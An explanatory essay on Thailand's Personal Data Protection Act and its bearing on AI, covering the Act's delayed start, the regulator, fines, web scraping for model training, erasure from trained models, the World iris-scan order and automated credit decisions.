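# Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act and the governance of AI

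## The Act, its delayed start and its regulator

The *Personal Data Protection Act, B.E. 2562 (2019)* is Thailand's first general law on how organisations handle information about people. (B.E. stands for Buddhist Era.) The Government Gazette published it in May 2019, and its main duties took effect on 1 June 2022, after two postponements. The Act binds private companies and much of the state, and its regulator, the Personal Data Protection Committee (PDPC), enforces it.

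None of the Act's 96 sections mentions artificial intelligence, but the Act matters for AI because Thailand had no general AI statute in mid-2026. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), the state body drafting one, released a new version of its draft AI Act for public hearing on 2 July 2026, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. The same firm's *Key Takeaways from Thailand's Data Privacy Day 2026* (2026) explains that the Act does not regulate AI itself but governs the personal data inside AI systems, and that the organisation using the system is responsible for misuse. The Act therefore covers a face-recognition gate or a tool that ranks job applicants, but not a model that forecasts rice yields from satellite images, even if a bad forecast causes serious damage.

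### Drafts, passage and two postponements

Thailand had discussed a data protection law for more than 20 years, according to the Asia Society. *Thailand's Draft Data Protection Bill* (Greenleaf and Suriyawongkul, 2018) gave two reasons why that year's bill was more likely to pass than the drafts of the previous decade. A mobile phone operator had exposed 46,000 customer records, including scans of identity cards and passports, apparently without legal consequences. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was also about to take effect, and Thai commentators kept citing its reach beyond Europe, often with exaggeration, as a problem for Thai business. The cabinet approved the bill on 22 May 2018, three days before the GDPR came into force.

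The National Legislative Assembly, then acting as parliament, accepted the bill in principle on 25 December 2018 (LawPlus) and passed it on 28 February 2019 (Hunton, *Thailand's National Legislative Assembly Passes Data Protection Law*). Greenleaf and Suriyawongkul, in *Thailand – Asia's Strong New Data Protection Law* (2019), called the Act the first explicitly GDPR-based law in Asia, though it left out some of the GDPR's newer principles.

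The Act was published on 27 May 2019. Under Section 2, the provisions creating the PDPC and its Office took effect the next day, while the chapters on duties, rights, complaints, civil liability and penalties were to take effect a year later.

Six days before that year ended, the government postponed those chapters without amending the Act, since section 4 allows classes of organisation to be exempted by royal decree. The Royal Gazette's first exemption decree (2020) exempted the bodies and businesses on an attached list until 31 May 2021. The stated reasons were that the rules were detailed and complex and needed advanced technology, and that many organisations, public and private, were not ready. The Royal Gazette's second exemption decree (2021), of 8 May 2021, extended the exemption to 31 May 2022, citing the same reasons and the worsening COVID-19 epidemic. The exempt organisations still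 had to keep data secure to a ministry standard, as DLA Piper's *Thailand postponed the implementation of the data protection act* (2021) pointed out.

Another difficulty, which the decrees did not mention, was that the regulator did not exist. Section 91 had allowed 90 days to appoint the PDPC's chair and expert members. Two years later they had still not been appointed, and draft rules on consent and complaints were waiting for a committee to approve them, as the Bangkok Post reported in *Controversial law on personal data again postponed, for another year*. Car and travel businesses had written to ask for a delay, and the Federation of Thai Industries objected to the prison terms. The epidemic may well explain why companies were unready, but the complaints chapter could not have worked in June 2021 even if they had been ready, because only the PDPC can appoint the panels that hear complaints.

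### The Act's terms, in one hospital

Suppose a Bangkok hospital buys a model that reads chest X-rays and flags likely tuberculosis.

Section 6 of the Act defines *personal data* as any information relating to a living person that makes it possible to identify that person, directly or indirectly. An X-ray labelled with the patient's name is personal data, and so is one labelled only with a hospital number, because the hospital can look up the number. The patient is the *data subject*, a term the Act uses throughout but does not define.

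The hospital is the *data controller* because it decides that the scans go through the model and what happens to the results. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, on the hospital's orders, it is a *data processor*, and section 40 requires the hospital to have an agreement controlling its work. If the vendor decides to keep the scans to improve its next product, it becomes a controller, because section 40 treats a processor that departs from its instructions as one. The PDPC's draft AI guidelines of February 2026, which are not binding, take much the same position on training and fine-tuning, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' summary. If the vendor's software runs inside the hospital and never sends a scan back, the vendor is neither controller nor processor under the section 6 definitions, and the hospital alone carries the duties.

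Every collection also needs a *lawful basis*, meaning consent or one of the exceptions to it. Section 24 has six exceptions: research, statistics and archives; danger to life or health; a contract with the data subject; a public task; legitimate interests that the person's fundamental rights do not outweigh; and a legal duty. The hospital's appointment list can rest on contract, but the X-ray is health data, which is sensitive under section 26. Sensitive data also includes religion, political opinion, criminal records and biometrics. To collect it, the controller needs explicit consent or a narrower exception, and legitimate interests is not one of these exceptions. One exception covers medical diagnosis when the collection is needed to comply with a law. Otherwise, the exception applies only if the collection is under the contract between patient and practitioner and a professional bound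 to secrecy holds the data.

So running a patient's scan through the model to diagnose that patient is fairly easy to justify, but any further purpose needs its own basis. The PDPC's Office is strict about this even when little is at stake. At its January 2026 event, its examples of violations included hospitals that used treatment records to send birthday cards.

### Reach abroad and exemptions

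A controller or processor in Thailand must follow the Act wherever the processing happens, so it still binds a Thai hospital that rents servers in Singapore. Under section 5, the Act also covers a company abroad if it offers goods or services to people in Thailand, paid or free, or monitors behaviour that takes place there. A free chatbot run from California for users in Chiang Mai is therefore covered. Protection against a foreign company depends on where a person is rather than on nationality, so a tourist in Phuket has it but a Thai student in Berlin does not. Section 37 also requires most such companies to name a representative in Thailand, with no limit on liability. It is unclear whether the Act covers a developer that copies Thai web pages for training but offers no service in Thailand, because copying old posts may not count as monitoring.

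Section 4 then takes six kinds of activity out of the Act. The table applies its wording to AI.

| Exemption | AI use outside the Act | Similar use still inside |
|---|---|---|
| Personal or household use | Sorting one's own family photos by face | The app company's own use of those photos |
| Public authorities' work on state security, public safety, money laundering, forensics or cybersecurity | Police face recognition in a crowd | A shopping centre's face recognition |
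| Media, fine arts and literature, within professional ethics or for the public interest | A newsroom's search of leaked files for names | The publisher's profiling of its readers for adverts |
| Parliament and its committees | Analysis of evidence to an inquiry | A party's profiling of voters |
| Courts, legal enforcement and criminal justice | A flight-risk score for a bail hearing | A law firm's document-review tool |
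| Credit bureaus and their members, under credit bureau law | A score built from bureau records | A lender's score built from phone use |

All of these except household users must still keep the data secure. Tilleke & Gibbins reported that a 2023 royal decree exempted further state activities from parts of the Act, including extradition and work against transnational crime, but kept the security duties. Greenleaf and Suriyawongkul had worried in 2019 about how far exemptions might extend. Their worry is well founded for AI, because a wrong output in policing, surveillance or criminal justice can deprive someone of their liberty, and the Act requires little in these areas beyond data security.

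### Who sits on the PDPC and what it can do

The PDPC has sixteen members, plus the secretary-general of its Office, who sits as member and secretary. Section 8 provides for:

- a chair with expertise in a relevant field;
- the permanent secretary of the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, as vice-chair;
- five senior officials: the permanent secretary of the Prime Minister's Office, the attorney general, and the heads of the Council of State, the Consumer Protection Board and the Rights and Liberties Protection Department;
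- nine experts in fields such as data protection, technology, law, health and finance.

The prime minister, the president of parliament, the ombudsman and the human rights commission each name two people to a panel that picks the regulator's chair and experts. The cabinet then appoints those chosen, and it can dismiss them for negligence, disgraceful behaviour or incapability. Greenleaf and Suriyawongkul called the regulator's lack of independence a major deficiency of the 2018 bill. The Act as passed still puts the digital economy minister in charge and lets the minister appoint the officials who investigate.

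Section 16 lets the PDPC issue rules, publish guidance, set criteria for sending data abroad and rule on what the Act means. Section 26 lets it name further types of sensitive data. With these powers, the committee can do much to regulate AI without new legislation. For example, it could rule that scraping counts as monitoring.

The PDPC appoints expert committees to handle individual cases. Under sections 72 to 75, they hear complaints, investigate, broker settlements and can compel anyone to hand over documents. If settlement fails, they can order a controller or processor to take corrective action by a deadline, or prohibit an act that harms the data subject. Under section 90, they can impose fines, or first issue a warning or an order to rectify. They must consider how serious the breach was and how large the business is. Section 74 makes their orders final, and Greenleaf and Suriyawongkul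 thought the rights of appeal could be clearer.

### Penalties and the enforcement record

The administrative fines have three main ceilings. A controller can be fined up to 1 million baht for paperwork failures, such as missing records or no privacy notice. The limit is 3 million baht for collecting data without a lawful basis, collecting more than necessary, changing the purpose the data is used for, or failing to secure data or report a breach. It rises to 5 million baht, roughly 150,000 US dollars, for violations involving sensitive data.

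Criminal penalties under section 79 apply only to the unlawful use, disclosure or transfer abroad of sensitive data. Merely collecting facial or fingerprint data without consent is not a crime under this section. If the offence is likely to damage someone or expose them to hatred or humiliation, the maximum penalty is six months in prison and a fine of 500,000 baht. If the aim is unlawful gain, the maximum rises to one year and 1 million baht. Section 81 extends the punishment to a responsible director or manager.

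The first large fine came in 2024. On 1 August 2025 the PDPC announced eight more fines in five cases. Tilleke & Gibbins' *More Than a Warning* (2025) describes each case.

| Who paid | What went wrong | Fine (baht) |
|---|---|---|
| State agency; its software developer | Attackers took data on 200,000 people from a web app with weak passwords | 153,120 each |
| Private hospital; its contractor | The contractor used medical records due for destruction to wrap sweets | 1,210,000; 16,940 |
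| Computer retailer | A leak fed a call-centre scam; no breach report, no data protection officer | 7,000,000 |
| Cosmetics company | A leak to call-centre scammers; no breach report | 2,500,000 |
| Toy company; its booking-system processor | An intruder altered about 200,000 records in ten minutes | 500,000; 3,000,000 |

These fines come to about 14.5 million baht. Linklaters gives the total to that date as nine orders in six cases and more than 21.5 million baht, which leaves about 7 million for the 2024 fine. The total was still just over 21.5 million baht in June 2026, according to a PDPC press release in RYT9's *PDPC's Fourth Anniversary*, which also reported that the Office had checked or advised 590,000 organisations.

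All eight of the 2025 fines were for poor security or the handling of a breach, and none was for using AI. But the most common complaints among the 2,672 the Office had recorded by January 2026 were about collecting more data than necessary, collecting it without a lawful basis, and using or disclosing it without one. The rules on these practices affect AI developers most directly. One plausible reason for the difference is that leaks are easy to prove, because the data turns up for sale or on paper used to wrap sweets, while showing that a company had no legitimate interest requires an argument.

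In July 2026 the regulator was investigating two more leaks, one tied to the Mor Prom health system and the other involving the data of about 200,000 users of an investor portal, according to RYT9's *PDPC Tightens Checks on Mor Prom and TSD Data Leaks*. In August the prime minister ordered checks on the systems of 300 government departments within 30 days, according to Thai PBS's *Prime Minister Orders Search for Cause of Data Leaks* (2026).

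### Are the ceilings too low?

A fine of 5 million baht would be negligible for a large AI company. The GDPR allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while the Thai ceilings do not rise with a company's income. The state agency in the 2025 cases paid less than one baht for each person whose data it lost.

The maximum fines do seem to add up, though. The computer retailer's fine of 7 million baht exceeds the limit for any single violation, but it equals the combined maximums for poor security (3 million), not reporting the breach (3 million) and having no data protection officer (1 million). The expert committee appears to have imposed the maximum fine for each failure separately. Even so, a dozen such failures would cost a global company very little.

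A better reply is that orders to stop and civil claims matter more than fines. An order to stop hurts a business more the more it depends on the data, as the order against the iris-scanning project World suggests, and civil claims grow with the number of people harmed. This argument is persuasive for a company with staff and assets in Thailand, because under section 74 the expert committee can have the property of a company that defies an order seized and auctioned. It is weaker for a company with neither, because the Act contains no power to block a foreign service and section 89, on its face, caps the fine for disobeying an expert committee at 500,000 baht, less than the penalty for a missing privacy notice.

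## Personal data as training material

The Act has no special rule on scraping or on training a model, so a company that does either has to work through the ordinary sections. For example, a Bangkok company building a Thai language model might use a crawler to copy several million public web pages, including forum threads, restaurant reviews, school websites and PDF notices posted by district offices. The people named on those pages would never have dealt with the company.

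### What a crawler may pick up

Much of the web text collected to train AI models is personal data. A review signed with a full name qualifies, and so does a thread under a nickname if the posts together reveal where the writer works and lives. An unsigned recipe does not, because nobody can identify its author from it. In an obituary, the Act covers the mourners' details but not the dead person's. Personal data on a page anyone can read is still covered, because section 4 has no exemption for public information.

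Some of the personal data that is public in Thailand should never have been published. Sivakorn, Malaivongs and Rujiratanapat (2026), in *Analysis of Personal Data Exposure in Thailand*, searched for national identification numbers with 619 queries on Google and Bing between March and May 2024. The queries combined Thai words for an ID card with file types, government or school domains, and the opening digits that each district uses. Software then extracted the text from PDFs, spreadsheets and Word files, and kept a 13-digit number only if the district code was real and the last digit matched the one calculated from the other twelve. This left 1,263,268 different numbers, equal to about 2 per cent of the population, and nearly three in five were on government sites ending in .go.th. The paper gives two counts of the files that held the numbers, 6,004 and 3,453.

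Most of the data became public without any hacking. The researchers read the 100 worst files from bodies under the Ministry of Interior and found that most were official registers the offices had published themselves. More than 60 of them listed vulnerable people, such as recipients of old-age allowances, people with disabilities and disaster victims. Files from other bodies included schoolchildren's religion and blood type, children's medication, and people's political affiliations.

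The researchers searched specifically for ID numbers, so their figures do not show how common such files are in an ordinary crawl. A crawler that skips spreadsheets would miss the files that held 81 per cent of the numbers. The company could also remove ID numbers easily with the same last-digit test, but a list of disability allowances would still name disabled people.

### Which lawful basis?

A company that crawls the web cannot realistically rely on consent. Under section 19 it would have to ask each person before or at the time of collection, in plain language and separately from other matters, and explain the purpose. People must be free to refuse and can normally withdraw consent later. A forum's terms of service do not provide this consent, because members agreed to the forum's purposes and not the company's. A licence might work if the forum asks its members for consent before selling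 the company access to its archive. Section 27 would then limit the company to the purpose it gave the forum when it requested the data.

The research exception in section 24(1) looks more promising. It depends on safeguards that the PDPC has now prescribed. The government's open-data catalogue lists the notification, which dates from B.E. 2566 (2023) and covers research on both ordinary and sensitive data. Enforcement began in April 2024. According to Sudsakorn and Pongsupap, in *Harmonizing research and privacy in Thailand*, research means systematic inquiry to generate new knowledge and includes research and development that builds on that knowledge. They conclude that technology businesses now have a clearer lawful basis for developing products.

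Treating this company's training as research is probably too generous. A university team that trains a model to study Thai dialects is plainly doing research, but a company that trains the fourth version of its chatbot on the same recipe is mostly doing engineering. Once the chatbot goes on sale, its daily use is not research. The safeguards would also be difficult for a company that crawls the web, because they require it to minimise the data and follow recognised ethical standards. Researchers must also get people's consent to take part in the research, separately from consent to data processing, unless one of a few exemptions applies. The company would need such an exemption to cover the millions of strangers whose data it collects.

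The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests. Section 24(5) covers other people's interests as well as the company's, so the company can cite Thai speakers who want a better model in their own language. It must show that it needs the data and that the fundamental rights of the people concerned do not outweigh those interests. This argument is reasonable for signed restaurant reviews but weak for a list of pupils with their ID numbers. Anyone may object under section 32, and the company must then stop using that person's data unless it can prove a compelling reason to continue. There is little official guidance on how to weigh these interests. Tilleke & Gibbins reported that in March 2026 the PDPC was still asking the public what guidance people wanted on choosing a legal basis.

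The Act probably allows careful scraping of ordinary personal data. It is much less likely to allow a crawler that collects everything and filters it later, because section 22 limits collection to what the purpose requires.

### Notice and new purposes

Section 25 forbids a company to collect personal data from anyone but the data subject unless it tells the person within thirty days and obtains consent, or relies on one of the exceptions to consent. A company that scrapes data on the basis of legitimate interest relies on such an exception, and it is unclear what notice it must then give.

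The detailed notice rules in section 25, including the exception for cases where notice is impossible, apply only to data "which requires consent", and the Thai text has the same limit. Read literally, they do not cover a scraper that relies on legitimate interests. But section 23 requires notice before or at the time of any collection, with or without consent, and has no exception for impossibility. If section 23 applies to scraping, a company breaks the law as soon as it copies a signed page without having notified the author.

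Neither result is sensible. The safest course is to treat the thirty-day rule and its exception as the standard for all scraping. The company would then have to take suitable measures to protect people and prove that notifying them is impossible or would obstruct its use of the data. It could prove this easily for an abandoned nickname, but not for a staff list with everyone's email address. A public page that names the crawled sites and offers a simple way to object seems to be the minimum protective measure.

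Section 21, on new purposes, matters more to the websites a crawler copies than to the crawler's operator. For example, a forum may have told its members that it would use their posts to run the forum. Training a model is a different purpose, so the forum must tell its members about the new use and get their consent, unless another provision of the Act allows it.

The PDPC's draft AI guidelines seem less strict on this point. They require a controller that repurposes data to notify people again, but allow it to do so by updating its privacy notice, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Seeks Feedback on Draft Data Protection Guidelines for AI* (2026). Updating the notice may be enough where the forum has a legitimate interest in training, but not where it needs consent, because guidelines cannot override the Act.

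### Why sensitive data is the hardest step

Section 26 has no exception for legitimate interests, so the company can't rely on its best argument when the crawler collects a page about someone's health, religion or criminal record. Two of the section's exceptions might seem to help.

One exception covers information that is public "with the explicit consent of the data subject". Being public is not enough, even if the person knows about it, so a cousin's post about someone's depression does not count as that person's consent. Someone who blogs about their own depression has arguably given explicit consent by publishing, though a cautious lawyer would want more.

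The other exception is for scientific, historical or statistical research. In both the Thai text and the English translation, it comes under a clause about what is necessary for complying with a law. Read strictly, it covers only research that a law requires, and no law requires a company to build a chatbot. Unlike the medical exception under the same clause, the research exception has no extra wording for cases where no law is involved, which makes the strict reading more persuasive. However, the PDPC's notification sets out how to do such research and requires an ethics committee to approve it in advance. That would be an elaborate procedure for the few researchers whom a law obliges to use sensitive data, so the PDPC may well have a looser reading in mind. A company that relies on the looser reading is still taking a risk.

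| What the crawler finds | Sensitive? | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| A restaurant review signed with a full name | No | Legitimate interests can plausibly cover it |
| A school's list of pupils with ID numbers | No | The pupils' rights probably outweigh the company's interest |
| A blogger's account of their own depression | Yes | Depends on whether publishing it counts as explicit consent |
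| A post about a neighbour's criminal record | Yes | No exception fits |
| A district office's list of disability allowances | Yes | No exception fits unless each person explicitly agreed to publication |

In practice, a company that trains a model on Thai web pages has to filter out health information, and no filter will catch every mention of an illness in several million pages. Almost any large crawl of the Thai web is therefore partly unlawful under a strict reading of the Act. The practical risk depends on which violations the regulator chooses to pursue, and so far it has mostly pursued data leaks.

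### What the draft AI guidelines add

The PDPC released the draft guidelines on 17 February 2026, held a public hearing two days later and took comments until 25 February. It is unclear whether a final version has appeared. Even a final version would not be binding, though Tilleke & Gibbins expects regulators to assess companies against it.

An AI provider that trains on its customers' data for its own purposes may become a controller under the draft. If a law firm's AI vendor became a controller by training on the firm's files, it would need its own lawful basis for using the personal data of every client named in them.

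Under the draft, an agreement with an AI vendor should prohibit training on client data without authorisation. It should also cover the deletion of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and of vector databases, which store text in numerical form so that a model can search it. A large customer can negotiate such a clause more easily than a small clinic that accepts a vendor's standard terms, but the clinic can at least choose a vendor whose terms already exclude training.

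Open-source models are a harder case. Under the draft, an organisation that deploys one remains the data controller and must assess the model's security and origin, including the possibility that its developer collected the training data unlawfully. Treating the organisation as the controller is reasonable for the data it puts in and the answers it gets out. If the model gives a stranger's ID number to a customer, the organisation is disclosing it. It is less clear how the organisation could be the controller of the original scrape, which the developer decided on. The organisation also cannot check the training data if the developer never published it.

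### Can anyone get their data out of a model?

Under section 33, people can ask a controller to erase, destroy or anonymise their data if the controller no longer needs it, if they withdraw consent and no other legal basis remains, if they successfully object, or if the controller collected it unlawfully. For a scraped list of disability allowances, unlawful collection is the obvious ground.

The duty to delete personal data has exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal claims, public tasks and research under section 24(1). Developers therefore have a second reason to describe their work as research, since doing so may let them keep data they would otherwise have to delete. But the exception does not cover research on sensitive data under section 26.

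The draft guidelines apply the right to erasure to caches, fine-tuning datasets and, where technically feasible, trained models. Deleting a page from a dataset is simple, but a trained model holds no separate record of the page, because training adjusts a huge number of weights and each weight reflects many documents. The sure method is to retrain the model without the page, which is far too expensive to do for one request. Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, try to adjust the finished model instead. Sivakorn and colleagues describe removal as technically challenging and often infeasible in practice.

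The draft lets the controller use other safeguards if removal is not feasible or would take disproportionate resources. The binding rules are stricter. They have applied since 11 November 2024 and give a controller 90 days to act on a request, according to Mondaq's *Thailand's Personal Data Protection Committee Issues Notification on the Deletion, Destruction*. If technical reasons prevent that, the controller must make the data inaccessible. A filter that stops a chatbot from answering questions about a named person might meet this requirement while the model stays on the company's servers, but not if the company has released the weights, because anyone can then run the model without the filter.

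The technical objection is sound for an existing model but weaker for the next one, because the company can delete the page from its dataset before the next training run at almost no cost. The objection is also a poor excuse for a developer that collected the data unlawfully, since the developer created the expense by training on it.

### A test of consent: the World case

The closest Thai case on bulk collection involves iris scans rather than text. World, a project of Sam Altman's company Tools for Humanity, scans people's irises with a device called the orb to show that they are human, and rewards them with cryptocurrency tokens. On 24 November 2025, the Thai authorities announced that they had ordered World to stop collecting iris data and to delete the data of 1.2 million people (Smalley, 2025, *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*). They also gave the operator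 seven days to report on its compliance.

The Nation's *Thailand orders halt to iris-scan crypto scheme, deletes 1.2m biometric records* (2025) gives the PDPC's two reasons for the order. The first was that the tokens were an inducement, so people had not consented freely. The second was that the company had described the scans as a check that someone was human, but the system also blocked repeat scans of the same person. This requires recognising individuals, which the PDPC regarded as going beyond the stated purpose. The second reason is more debatable, because a project that promises one account per human has to detect repeat visitors somehow. The trouble may be that the company did not explain this clearly.

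The company replied that it had complied with all Thai rules and that the suspension could affect "millions of users" who relied on the technology to protect them from fraud. It paused the service, and a court challenge was planned, according to Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics*. The Department of Special Investigation then opened a special case over a possible computer crime. Its *MOJ, MDES, and DSI updated on the case of World Coin* (2026) reported on 30 January that most participants had come for the tokens and had misunderstood, or not known about, the consent they were giving. It is unclear whether any court has ruled on the order or whether the company has deleted the data.

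The World case concerned biometric identity, not model training, but it is relevant to AI developers who pay people for data. A company that offers Thais 200 baht for a set of face scans to train a recognition system needs explicit consent, and after the World order it can't assume that a signature given in return for money is valid consent. The order doesn't show whether a regulator would make a developer delete a model as well as the data used to train it.

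### Sending data abroad

Few Thai companies train or run large models entirely on machines in Thailand. Under section 28, a controller that sends personal data abroad must make sure that the destination has adequate protection, with some exceptions. These include transfers that are necessary for a contract with the data subject, and transfers to which the data subject consents knowing that the protection is inadequate. Section 29 also allows transfers under a corporate group's data protection policy, if the PDPC's Office has certified it, or under safeguards that let people enforce their rights. The PDPC's detailed rules took effect on 24 March 2024, according to Thailand Business News.

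In August 2026 these rules were debated publicly over TH-AI Passport, a government project that combines online learning with access to foreign AI models. Critics on social media claimed that the project's terms of reference required it to store and process data only in Thailand, but that it was sending Thai people's data abroad. Post Today's *ไขความจริง TH-AI Passport โต้ข่าวนำข้อมูลคนไทยส่งออกนอกประเทศ* (2026) pointed out that the terms only "promote" local storage and processing. Wetang Phuangsup, secretary-general of the national digital economy commission, replied for the government that the project would store and process all personal data, learning records and usage data in Thailand. He added that the system would mask sensitive information before sending a prompt to a foreign provider, and that the provider could not keep the prompt or use it to develop models.

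The critics asked for more than the Act requires, because section 28 sets conditions on transfers but does not require data to stay in Thailand. But the government's answer relies heavily on the masking. If the masking removes everything that could identify the user, no personal data leaves the country and section 28 does not apply. Removing names and ID numbers does not always do that. A user who asks for help with a letter about her debts, and mentions that she is the only vet in a small district, has identified herself without giving her name. Her prompt is still personal data when it reaches a server abroad, so the project needs a lawful way to send it there.

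## Decisions made by automated systems

Sections 30 to 36 of the Act set out the rights of data subjects. People can get a copy of their data, move it to another company, object to its use, restrict its use, and have it erased or corrected. As published in the Government Gazette, these sections do not give people the right to refuse an automated decision, meaning one that a computer system makes with at most nominal human involvement, or to demand that a person review it.

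### The right Thailand left out

The GDPR contains such a right in Article 22. Under its terms, which GDPR.eu reproduces in *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, people can refuse to let a computer system alone make a decision about them if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then there must be safeguards, which may include human intervention, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains. A European bank that can show it needs to automate loan decisions may therefore do so, but a rejected applicant can ask for a person to review the refusal.

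Thailand has no equivalent to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, last reviewed in January 2025, lists no Thai restrictions on automated decisions or profiling. DataGuidance (2024), comparing the two laws, found that the Thai Act also gives people no right to know when decisions are automated. In a Thai journal article, Kitikusoun and Wuttidittachotti (2025) propose amending section 23 to make controllers disclose such decisions and let people object or ask for human review.

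Section 39 covers record-keeping. The only reasons it requires a controller to record are those for rejecting a data subject's request or objection. A bank must therefore record why it refused to show a customer her file, but not why it refused her a loan. Section 40 covers the duties of processors, such as following the controller's instructions and keeping data secure. Neither section creates a duty to explain automated decisions, though they are commonly misread that way.

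### A refused loan

Suppose a woman who runs a food stall in Khon Kaen applies for a loan of 80,000 baht through her bank's app. A model turns her application form, account history and credit bureau file into a score, and the app rejects her application within seconds. No employee sees the case. The bank's records list her monthly income as 3,000 baht instead of 30,000.

A bank that uses a model to decide on a loan application must give the applicant the notice required by section 23 of the Act. The notice covers the purpose of collecting the data, what data is collected, how long the bank will keep it, who may receive it and what rights the applicant has. "To assess your loan application" would probably be enough as a purpose. The bank does not have to disclose that a model makes the decision or which factors the model uses.

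After the refusal, she can ask for a copy of her data under section 30, and the bank normally has thirty days to provide it. This is her most useful right, because the copy should show the wrong income. She can also ask for the score, which is personal data because it relates to her and the bank can link it to her name. But she can learn very little from a score of 512 if she does not know the pass mark or what lowered it.

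The PDPC's draft rules on access requests would not help much. *Thailand Launches Consultation On Draft Rules For Data Subject Access Requests* (Lalitkomon, 2026) lists what a controller would have to disclose: data collected from the person, data obtained elsewhere, the source of any data obtained without consent, and the details already required by sections 23 and 39. The list omits the logic of a decision and the reasons for it. A score that the bank calculated itself may not be covered either, since the bank neither collected it from her nor obtained it elsewhere, although the list is only a minimum. The bank could also refuse a request that would harm someone's trade secrets, and lenders tend to regard their scoring formulas as trade secrets.

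A loan applicant probably cannot object to a bank's use of her data. Apart from direct marketing and research, section 32 covers only data that a controller collected without consent for a public task or for legitimate interests. To assess her application, the bank can instead rely on section 24(3), which covers steps taken at a person's request before a contract. If the same bank used a model to screen her account for fraud on the basis of legitimate interests, she could object, and the bank would have to prove a compelling reason to continue. Even a successful objection only stops the bank from using her data, so it does not help someone who wants the bank to reassess her properly.

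A request for correction is more promising. Section 35 requires the bank to keep her data accurate, up to date, complete and not misleading, and section 36 covers her request to correct it. If the bank does not act on the request, it must record the request and its reasons, and she can complain to an expert committee. Once the bank corrects her income, she can apply again, but the Act does not require it to reconsider the first application. She could argue that the old score is misleading because the bank calculated it from a false figure. This argument seems sound, but it would fail if every input were correct and the model gave too much weight to her district.

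The Act sets no fine for breaching section 35 or for ignoring a request under section 36, except where the bank fails to keep the required record. It also imposes no general duty to treat people fairly. In the unofficial English translation, the word "fairness" appears only in the rules for choosing members of the PDPC and of the commission that supervises its Office.

A complaint under section 73 must allege a breach of the Act or of a notification issued under it. A person can complain that a bank ignored a request for their data, but not only that an automated system turned them down. Section 72 might offer a way round this, because it also lets an expert committee investigate acts involving personal data that damage the data subject, and that wording doesn't mention a breach. A committee would probably not use it to order a review of a lawful refusal, however.

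### Suing the bank

Under section 77, a controller or processor must pay for damage caused by its breach of the Act, even if the breach was neither intentional nor negligent. It is not liable if it proves that the cause was force majeure, the data subject's own conduct or compliance with an official's lawful order. An error by an automated system is not among these defences. Under section 78, a court can add punitive damages of up to twice the actual compensation. The person must claim within three years of learning of the damage and who is liable, or within ten years of the wrongful act.

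If the stall owner borrowed elsewhere and paid 12,000 baht more in interest, a court could award her that amount plus up to 24,000 baht in punitive damages. She would have to show that the bank breached the Act by keeping inaccurate data and that the wrong income figure caused the refusal, but not that anyone at the bank was careless. The bank could reply that it would have refused her anyway because her account was overdrawn twice last year.

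She can hardly answer this without a reason for the refusal, so the lack of a right to an explanation also weakens her claim for damages. She may do best to complain first about the inaccurate data, because an expert committee can order the bank to hand over its records of the decision, though few people would go to so much trouble over 12,000 baht.

### The credit bureau exemption

If a bank is a member of a credit bureau, section 4(6) exempts its use of an applicant's bureau file from most of the Act, but not its use of her application form and account history. When a credit score combines all three, the sensible reading is that the exemption covers only the bureau data, because otherwise a bank could avoid most of the Act by adding one bureau record to every file. It is unclear whether the PDPC or a court has ruled on this.

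Despite the exemption, the Credit Information Business Act of 2002 gives people the right to check and correct their bureau data, and to know the reason when a lender refuses them credit because of it. She is therefore not entitled to a reason if the bank rejected her application because of its own mistake about her income.

The exemption for credit bureaus in section 4(6) would also limit any attempt to copy Article 22. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, which Kitikusoun and Wuttidittachotti discuss, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's production of a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if lenders rely heavily on the score. A Thai version of Article 22 would not cover a credit bureau's scores unless parliament also changed section 4(6).

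### What the draft AI guidelines would add

The PDPC's draft AI guidelines are meant to fill much of this gap. Tilleke & Gibbins reported that the guidelines' examples of high-risk AI include automated decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects", which is almost the wording of Article 22. The other examples are large-scale use of sensitive data to train models, systematic monitoring of behaviour in public spaces, and generative AI that could produce defamatory or misleading content about people.

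For these uses, the draft calls for a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), starting at the design stage. A DPIA is a written study of the risks to people and how to reduce them. It should assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and examine risks such as bias, outputs that nobody can explain, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs personal data from a model. An earlier PDPC guideline on privacy notices already recommended a DPIA for some uses of AI, according to Baker McKenzie, but the Act does not expressly require one.

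The draft also has examples for particular sectors.

| Use of AI | What the draft asks for | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Explainable and fair scoring, with human oversight of refusals | Accurate data, but no reasons or review |
| Recruitment and performance reviews | Audits for algorithmic bias | Nothing specific on bias |
| Support for medical diagnosis | A physician's final decision | Rules on health data, but none on who decides |

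Human oversight of credit refusals would help the stall owner considerably if the employee reviewing them had the time and authority to overturn the model's decisions. An employee who confirms 300 refusals an hour would not notice that an income of 3,000 baht is implausible for someone whose account receives ten times as much.

The draft recommends bias audits, but the Act makes them difficult for some of the people most likely to need them. An employer can compare how often a hiring model shortlists men and women, because sex is not on section 26's list of sensitive data. To check whether the model disadvantages disabled applicants, the employer needs to know who is disabled, and that is sensitive data. It would usually need applicants' explicit consent, and some would reasonably prefer not to tell a prospective employer about a disability.

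The rule on diagnosis works well when a hospital's model flags a scan for tuberculosis and a doctor then examines it. It is less clear what happens to scans the model does not flag. If no doctor looks at them, the model has in effect made the final decision for those patients, and a missed case may be worse than a false alarm.

### Can guidance create a duty?

The PDPC's chair, Thienchai Na Nakorn, told the news service MLex that the regulator was preparing AI guidance for release later in 2026. According to *Thailand urges businesses to use privacy law to strengthen AI governance* (Galvez, 2026), the regulator was also urging organisations not to wait for an AI law, because the Act already provides an enforceable framework for AI systems that process personal data. The Act does provide this for the data that goes into a model, but whether it does so for decisions depends on what the guidance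 can do.

The guidelines can oblige a bank to review its refusals only if the PDPC has the power to issue them, they spell out a duty already in the Act, and someone can enforce them.

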